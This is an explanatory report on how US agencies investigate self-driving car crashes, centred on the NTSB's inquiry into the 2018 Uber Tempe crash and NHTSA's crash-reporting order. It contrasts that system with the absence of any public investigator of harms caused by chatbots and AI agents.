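# Why accidents involving self-driving cars and robots are investigated differently from harms caused by chatbots and AI agents

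## Who investigates when a machine causes harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone in the United States, the kind of system largely determines who investigates. Embodied AI, which controls a physical machine such as a car, drone or robot arm, mostly comes under safety agencies that are older than the technology. No agency has the job of finding out what went wrong when a chatbot or an AI agent causes harm. A chatbot answers people in text or speech. An agent runs on the same kind of language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text), but it uses software tools to act over many steps, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files.

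Two cases show the difference. In the first, three public bodies looked into a crash that caused minor injuries. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between two stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates transport accidents, the taxi was traveling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, and she walked to the curb with minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) lists Waymo and the city's police as participants in the board's investigation. On the day of the crash, Waymo contacted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety,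 and the agency opened its own investigation five days later. The police were also reviewing the crash, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

The second case is a suicide after long use of a chatbot. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions one such case, a teenager's death over which Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, reached a settlement. After such a death, the local police and a medical examiner establish how the person died. Nobody has a standing duty to obtain the conversations, examine the model and work out why it answered as it did. Those findings become public only if the family sues, a consumer-protection agency looks into the case, or the company decides to publish something.

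### Four jobs that go by one name

People use "investigation" for at least four jobs. The first is collecting reports to establish that something happened and how often. The second is finding causes, which may lie well beyond the machine, in training, supervision or a badly drafted rule. The third is forcing somebody to change the product. The fourth is assigning blame or compensation, which means deciding who pays or goes to prison.

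These jobs interfere with one another. An engineer who expects to be cross-examined in a damages suit has good reason to say little to an investigator who only wants to know why the brakes came on late. For vehicles, American law deals with this by giving the jobs to different bodies. NHTSA collects the reports and forces the remedy, the NTSB finds causes, and courts, insurers, police and prosecutors handle blame and money. The roles overlap somewhat because NHTSA also has to understand a failure before it can act on it, but it has the narrower task of deciding whether a product has a safety defect that the manufacturer must fix.

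### NHTSA: reports, defects and recalls

NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation and gets its authority from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under that law, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards and do not need the government's approval before selling them. NHTSA uses its powers once the cars are on the road. It can demand records and written answers, inspect vehicles and premises, issue subpoenas and seek civil penalties. It can also require regular reporting, and since 2021 its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

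Any such report may start a defect investigation, as happened after the Santa Monica crash, which left one child with minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency opened a "preliminary evaluation", the first formal stage, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's driving system. The agency wanted to know whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intended its software to behave in such places, and what the company did after the impact. A preliminary evaluation can close without action or lead to a longer engineering analysis and then a recall.

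In a recall, a manufacturer fixes a safety defect under rules set by law. A company that concludes its vehicles have such a defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix it for free. If the company disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing its case. The agency seldom has to do this because companies usually file a recall themselves when it presses them, so a recall announced as "voluntary" may still have followed pressure from NHTSA.

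The remedy for a robotaxi may be new software. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a Waymo recall that followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. After a recall is filed, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was adequate. It opened one covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

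### The NTSB: causes without enforcement

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" or causes of an accident and recommends changes to prevent similar accidents, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. These are safety investigations in the strict sense, meaning that they seek causes and recommend changes without deciding guilt.

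An NTSB investigation starts with notification and proceeds through fact gathering and analysis to a final report. A long effort to get the recommendations adopted follows. The board aims to finish the investigation itself within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. If a crash turns out to be a crime, local police or the FBI take the lead.

The board has strong powers to gather facts. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, including for personal electronic devices, that a federal court will enforce. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* lets them inspect electronic records too, which matters a good deal when software was driving. Unless investigators suspect a crime, the board's inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies, and the board alone decides when and how anyone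 tests the evidence. NHTSA may also run its own investigation, as it did in Santa Monica, but it takes no part in determining probable cause.

Congress deliberately separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, which left it free to criticize the department's own regulators. The U.S. Code's *General organization* provides for five members, no more than three from the same political party, and allows the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

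It is unclear how effective this protection still is. The Trump administration dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, and when he sued, it argued that the protection was unconstitutional (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, citing reports that he drank on the job and harassed staff, which he denied (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the equivalent protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision exposes the heads of most independent regulatory agencies to dismissal at will. A court might treat the NTSB differently because it writes no regulations, but it would be rash to count on that. The board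 is still separate from the regulator and the companies, but its members may no longer be secure from dismissal by the President.

The board has about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every aircraft engine or driving system, so it borrows them through what it calls the party system. The investigator in charge may designate an organization as a "party" if its staff, activities or products were involved and it can supply qualified technical people, who then work under the board's direction. The NTSB's *The Party System* excludes anyone in a legal or litigation position, and federal rules also exclude representatives of claimants and insurers. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the board its findings, including any it considers legally privileged, though it can ask the board not to publish those. A party that withholds information can lose its status.

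Companies accept these terms partly because party status lets them learn the facts as they emerge. They check the factual reports for accuracy and may submit proposed findings, which go into a public file. The board's staff do the analysis and write the final report without the companies.

Letting a company help investigate its own product is risky, but one safeguard is that parties with different interests watch each other. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, introduced five parties to the inquiry into a cargo plane crash that killed 15 people: the manufacturer, the airline, a maintenance firm, the airline division of the Teamsters labor union and the aviation regulator. Each knew things that could embarrass another. In Santa Monica, by contrast, the parties were Waymo and the local police, and only Waymo knows how its driving system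 works from the inside. The safeguard is weaker when the developer is the only expert involved, as would usually be the case with a language model.

Homendy, who chairs the board, also told the parties that she would allow no questions about fault, outside litigation or legal liability. Federal law supports that rule by barring the use of any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. The law also strictly limits litigants' access to cockpit and vehicle voice or video recordings. The bar on evidence covers the board's conclusions but not the investigators' factual reports, which plaintiffs can and do use. Companies can therefore still be sued, but the board's finding of cause does not decide whether they are liable.

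The board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer them in writing but need not follow them, and a private company can ignore them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reports that companies such as airlines and manufacturers typically adopt the recommendations, which suggests that a credible public account of an accident can influence companies without the threat of a penalty.

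The board also investigates very few cases of this kind. It must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but it can choose which road crashes to investigate. By April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed investigations and two in progress. For most robotaxi crashes, the public therefore gets a report to NHTSA but no finding of cause.

### What exists for language models

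For chatbots and agents, some body does part of each job, but the search for causes has no public owner.

Developers decide whether to publish accounts of their own failures and what to include. The best-known collection outside the companies is the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and failures that Sean McGregor began building in late 2018, following the example of aviation and nuclear power. He started it with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and now runs it through the Responsible AI Collaborative. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on the database for its common framework for reporting AI incidents. But the database depends on what others have already made public, and its editors cannot issue subpoenas, demand conversation logs, or compel a company to answer questions.

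McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. Eight years later, he concedes that this has not happened as he had hoped, and he attributes this mostly to the risk of lawsuits. An incident record documents a harm, which is the first thing a plaintiff has to prove. An opposing lawyer would want to find a candid internal account of why a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt himself. The risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits are pending. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products in the same way.

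He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That may well make the next model safer, but it keeps the findings within one company, whereas a party to an NTSB inquiry must share its internal review's findings with the board.

Any remedies come from consumer-protection law. The FTC can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have comparable powers under state law. The resulting orders can change how a product works. But these agencies investigate whether a company broke the law, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without anyone having deceived a customer. The FTC's members also lost their protection from dismissal in June 2026.

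That leaves the courts, which handle most compensation and incidentally uncover some of the facts. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal messages and chat records that no regulator has asked for. But each side collects evidence to win, much of that evidence may stay under seal, and cases usually settle before anyone makes a finding. Some recent laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers to report incidents to the authorities, though McGregor notes that they cover only the most serious or safety-critical ones.

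### Where agents fall

Agents fit badly into this division. A car injures people by hitting them. A chatbot's words cause harm only through a person who reads them and then acts, so there is nearly always an argument about how much the words contributed. An agent can cause harm directly, as a car does, by deleting a database, sending a payment or logging in to somebody else's computer. But it is built as a chatbot with tools, by the same companies from the same models, and its failures leave no physical wreckage for an investigator to examine.

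Legal authority to investigate an accident depends on its setting, not on the technology involved. The NTSB may investigate any accident connected with the transport of people or property if it judges the accident catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. If an AI agent that schedules freight trains sent two of them onto the same track, the board could subpoena the agent's developer. But no federal accident investigator would have the authority to find out why the same agent erased a hospital's patient records.

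Security law might fill part of the gap. McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they already have ways of sharing information about software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. That would cover an agent that broke into another company's network, but not a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Breaking into a computer is also a crime, which could bring in the FBI. But the main federal law against hacking depends on intent, so it may be hard to apply when an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

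## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: how a safety board finds causes

The NTSB's inquiry into the death of Elaine Herzberg is the standard example of a full investigation into an AI system's failure. On the night of March 18, 2018, Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. A human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Herzberg's death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

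Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In it, the investigators worked outward from the software to the operator, then Uber's management, and finally the state and federal governments.

### The evidence

The board learned of the crash the next day and sent specialists in roads, vehicles, company operations, human performance and data recorders. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department joined the investigation as parties. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the board's investigator Ensar Becic led the group that studied the driving system, and its other two members were a senior Uber manager and a technical adviser from Volvo.

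Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The data included video from inside and outside the car and a log of everything the operator did on the car's tablet. At the investigators' request, Uber also produced a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build a timeline. The board's report mentions no subpoena.

The investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's movements against data from Volvo's factory-installed modules, and the two matched. Only Uber's logs recorded how its software had interpreted the objects around the car, so the board had to rely on those logs, which no federal rule required Uber to keep.

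### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path. It based the prediction on the object's tracking history, meaning its past positions, and on a "goal" that came with the label. For instance, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

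The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
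| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

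The predictions kept resetting because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Each relabeling turned Herzberg into a new object with no known speed, which the software usually predicted would stay still. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. She was walking across the lanes, and the software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

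Even if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because Uber had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed and direction, but only if it had kept tracking her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber called it "action suppression", and it applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than about 0.7 g, or a sharper onset of braking than the software allowed. The experimental system detected hazards that did not exist, and Uber did not want the car to brake violently for them. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. When it ended, the software would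 brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an unavoidable impact.

By the time the delay began, braking within the software's limits could no longer have prevented the crash, though without the delay the car might have hit Herzberg more slowly. The chance to avoid her was lost in the preceding four seconds, while the software was relabeling her.

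The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the board also had a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

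### The operator

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction. According to streaming records, a television show had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

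The investigators then asked whether an attentive driver would have done better. The car's video shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video. The car had been coming out of a curve, so the board did not assume that a good driver would have noticed her as early as the radar did. It still concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

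Uber already prohibited phones at the wheel, so the board looked at why the rule had not worked, rather than ending its inquiry with the distracted operator and advice to put phones away.

### From the operator to the company

Part of the answer was automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. The board cited decades of research on it in settings from air traffic control to shipping. People become worse at catching a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

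About five months before the crash, Uber had made the problem worse by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The change also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or noticed a colleague watching television.

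Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Those violations should have suggested a wider problem, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone at the company had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also filled that role. One result was that Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, but its software did not account for jaywalking.

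The board expected experimental software to make mistakes, so it did not treat the wrong labels as a sufficient explanation. It asked what safeguards Uber had for when the software failed. Uber had turned off the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman at the time, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

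### From the company to its regulators

Arizona required almost nothing of a company testing with a person in the car. A company testing empty cars had to send the state a written statement that the cars met some basic conditions, but Uber filed nothing because it always had an operator aboard.

Federal oversight was largely voluntary. NHTSA invited developers to publish "safety self-assessments" covering 12 topics, but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one by the time of the board's report, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes Becic as saying that some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures". Jennifer Homendy, then an ordinary board member, accused NHTSA of putting technology ahead of saving lives.

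### Probable cause and criminal guilt

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The board did not name NHTSA in its probable-cause statement, although it criticized the agency at length elsewhere in the report.

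Most of the board's analysis and all six of its recommendations concerned organizations. But because the list begins with the operator, anyone who read only the first sentence would think that the board mainly blamed the operator.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, so the criminal case concerned only Vasquez. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

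Her lawyers disputed part of the board's account. According to LAist, they said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program for Uber employees. The streaming records cannot settle this, because they show what was playing and not where she was looking. The camera's view did not include the bottom of the console, though it did record her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and putting it there. No trial tested the two versions, because the case ended in a plea.

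The difference affects how much blame she deserves, but it changes little of the board's advice. An operator reading work messages would also have been looking away from the road without anyone at Uber noticing. If anything, her lawyers' version makes the company's part in the crash look larger. One of them told the judge that a crash had only been a matter of time with a single employee in the car.

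### What became of the recommendations

The board recommended that NHTSA make the safety self-assessments mandatory for anyone testing automated driving on public roads, and that it evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application with a plan for managing risks, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

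NHTSA (2020) declined within three months, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. The board had acknowledged how hard it is to measure whether a driving system perceives the road correctly. This difficulty is a fair reason for caution in grading the assessments, but a weaker one for not collecting them. NTSB (2023) told another federal agency that NHTSA was failing to provide the safeguards needed for testing on public roads.

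In April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations to NHTSA as "Open – Unacceptable Response". The two to Arizona were "Open – Await Response", more than six years after the board issued them. The administrators' association had done what the board asked by the end of 2020, but the board had asked it only to inform and encourage. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that the recommendation to Uber stayed open until April 2024, by which time another developer had bought the unit.

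This record supports a common criticism of the board, that its advice is easy to ignore. Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020) pointed out that both NHTSA and Tesla had ignored its advice before. Critics can also object that 20 months is a long time in a field where software changes every few weeks.

The criticism that the process was slow is easier to answer, because much of the improvement came before the final report. The board published preliminary findings in May 2018, about two months after the crash, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018). It also raised safety problems directly with Uber during the inquiry. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it had two operators in each car, live monitoring of their attention and a separate safety department. It kept the Volvo's emergency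 braking on and limited its cars to 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when it relabeled the object, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed braking. Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, had meanwhile issued testing guidance that state officials said was significantly influenced by the crash.

The board cannot take all the credit. Uber had stopped testing on its own the day after the crash, Arizona's governor had suspended the company's permission to test there, and Uber had commissioned an outside review. But the board also released more than 400 pages of evidence before its final meeting, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, so engineers at rival companies could study the failure without relying on Uber's account.

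The complaint that the board's advice is ignored is harder to dismiss. Uber changed a great deal after the crash, but its competitors did not have to. When the board finished its report, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 do not solve this problem, because they cover crashes that have already happened, not a developer's safety plans before testing.

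## The US order that makes companies report automated-vehicle crashes

When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, NHTSA had no rule specifically for reporting crashes that involved driving automation. It has had one since June 29, 2021, when it issued the Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving while engaged (levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale), and level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay attentive. Millions of privately owned cars now have level 2 systems.

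The 1966 Safety Act lets NHTSA demand reports from any person "by general or special order", so the agency could issue this order without a new law. It did need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal demands for paperwork. In its *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021), NHTSA asked for emergency processing the day before the order came out. The agency then served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

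### Why the older reports were not enough

Carmakers were already sending NHTSA "early warning" reports about deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why these were of little use for monitoring automated vehicles. The reports came only once a quarter and did not identify which vehicles had automated features. A manufacturer had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect, and small manufacturers did not have to report injuries at all. Companies that ran robotaxis but did not build them generally did not have to report.

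The delay mattered because evidence from a crash can disappear within days, and a company can change its software remotely between quarterly reports. Requiring an allegation was probably the worse flaw. A victim's family may not know that software was steering the car, so nobody alleges a defect and the regulator doesn't hear about the crash. Under the order, a company must report any sufficiently serious crash in which the system was on, whether or not anyone blames the automation.

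### Who must report, and when

The order binds only the companies it names. In May 2026 it named 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software. Car owners and independent dealers have no duties under it, and a new company has none until NHTSA serves it with the order.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the truck behind it swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi's company may have to report the crash because its car contributed to it.

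For a crash to be reportable, the system must also have been engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, companies would not have to report a crash if the system switched off just before impact, as Uber's did in Tempe. The window also covers crashes in which a driver takes over too late or is confused about who is driving. Since 2023, failed attempts to switch the system on during the window have also counted.

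The deadline then depends on the outcome. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, a company has five calendar days to report a crash if:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away, if the crash involved an automated driving system

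It makes no difference whether the person hurt or the vehicle towed was the company's own.

Companies do not have to report milder Level 2 crashes. For automated driving systems, they must report milder crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it hit another vehicle or an object. For example, a company must report a crash in which its robotaxi scrapes a pole and does $200 of damage, but not one in which another car bumps the robotaxi at a red light and does the same amount of damage.

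All these deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which may be well after the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report without waiting to verify the facts, so first reports are often incomplete. If it later learns something materially different about a serious crash, it must send an update the following month.

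### How the order changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, mainly changed how companies filed their reports. The second took effect in May 2023 and introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third took effect on June 16, 2025. The table draws on NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the 2025 version.

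| | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in any way | 1 day if involved in any way | 5 days, only if a vehicle hit the person |
| Airbag or tow-away only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days; tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
| Milder crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, above $1,000 or within the exceptions |
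| Month with nothing to report | Report required | Report required | No report |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |
| Maximum for a related series of violations | About $115.0 million | About $131.6 million | About $139.4 million |

The 2025 version also ended most duplicate reporting. If a robotaxi's manufacturer, software developer and operator all know about a crash, one report is now enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA had found that duplicates added little and sometimes made one crash look like two.

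Under the narrower rule on vulnerable road users, companies no longer have to report some informative crashes. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb, a robotaxi brakes, and the car behind gently hits it. Under earlier versions of the order, the company had one day to report this crash because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. Now the company doesn't have to report it if nobody goes to a hospital and the damage stays under $1,000. But engineers might well want to know how often robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

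NHTSA gave three practical reasons for replacing the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. Commenters had also told the agency that rushing made reports less accurate. And in NHTSA's experience, most companies contacted it directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. The first reason is persuasive, because a faster report has little benefit if the agency doesn't follow up for several days. The last is weaker, because it relies on companies to volunteer bad news.

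NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. It attributes the drop partly to lighter requirements and partly to companies' experience and its own improved estimates. It assumes that each report takes two hours of work, with one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager. At the wages NHTSA uses, this costs the whole industry about $2.4 million a year.

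### What the carmakers and Consumer Reports wanted

NHTSA invited comments on the order in March 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the country, objected to continuing it in its present form. The alliance said that NHTSA's forecast of Level 2 crash reports was too low, and that the number of reports is the wrong measure of the burden because a company must examine every crash it hears about to find the ones it has to report. Its members and other manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022. Not all involved cars with driver assistance, but the number gives some idea of how much material companies have to sort through.

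The alliance is probably right that NHTSA underestimates the work, but the order is still not expensive. Even at ten times NHTSA's estimate, it would cost about $24 million a year, spread over more than 100 companies.

The alliance also wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, since the driver remains responsible and the agency has other sources of information about defects. It pointed out that roughly half of new 2025 model-year vehicles were available with combined steering assistance and adaptive cruise control. It argued that a reporting system that covers most new cars should go through ordinary rulemaking, not be imposed by an order that the agency can issue by itself.

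NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that it would keep collecting them. The growing number of cars with Level 2 systems seems a better reason to keep the reports than to drop them, because a defect in a common system can hurt more people. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because an emergency measure from 2021 has become a lasting obligation, and NHTSA itself now wants to turn it into a regulation.

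The alliance also proposed shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, to match the rule that European authorities apply. NHTSA kept the longer window to allow for the handover between car and driver and to keep new reports comparable with old ones. A five-second window would have covered the Tempe crash, but it might miss a crash in which the driver took over from the system ten seconds before impact and never regained proper control of the car.

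Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, supported the order but thought it let companies withhold too much from the public. Companies may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. NHTSA still receives the full text, but the public version may leave these items blank. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as a business secret.

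Consumer Reports also objected that a company only has to report crashes it has notice of, so a company that collects less information has fewer duties. It cited the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Level 2 system made by Ford. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports wanted to require any company with the technical ability to monitor its cars to find and report such crashes.

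NHTSA answered that the order's definition of "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form. That is true, but it does not address the objection, because Ford had no information until somebody posted about the crash.

The agency received 14 comments and changed nothing in response. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would have added to companies' work. The order therefore does not cover cases such as Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses, which led to a recall even though no crash had occurred.

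### Where the order stands

The 2025 order states that it runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so it will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. The order also needs paperwork approval from the budget office, because under federal law nobody has to answer an agency's request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The office last granted approval for three years in March 2023, and NHTSA asked for a three-year "reinstatement" in May 2026.

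A permanent regulation would remove the need to keep renewing the order. While the 2023 version was in force, the law firm Honigman reported that NHTSA planned to propose one that November, and that it might require companies to report how many vehicles they had deployed and how far those vehicles had traveled. Another law firm, Sidley, reported that the proposal was still on the government's agenda in spring 2025. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA was still only planning the proposal, and it rejected mileage reporting under the current order. It is therefore doubtful that the eventual rule will require mileage reporting.

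NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It predicts 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes, which it says matches the number it has been receiving. It also predicts 5,425 first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, and expects 2,810 of those crashes to be serious enough for the five-day deadline. The agency publishes the reports every month.

### What the numbers cannot show

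The order does not require companies to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles drive. Ranking companies by safety from their crash reports would require this information most.

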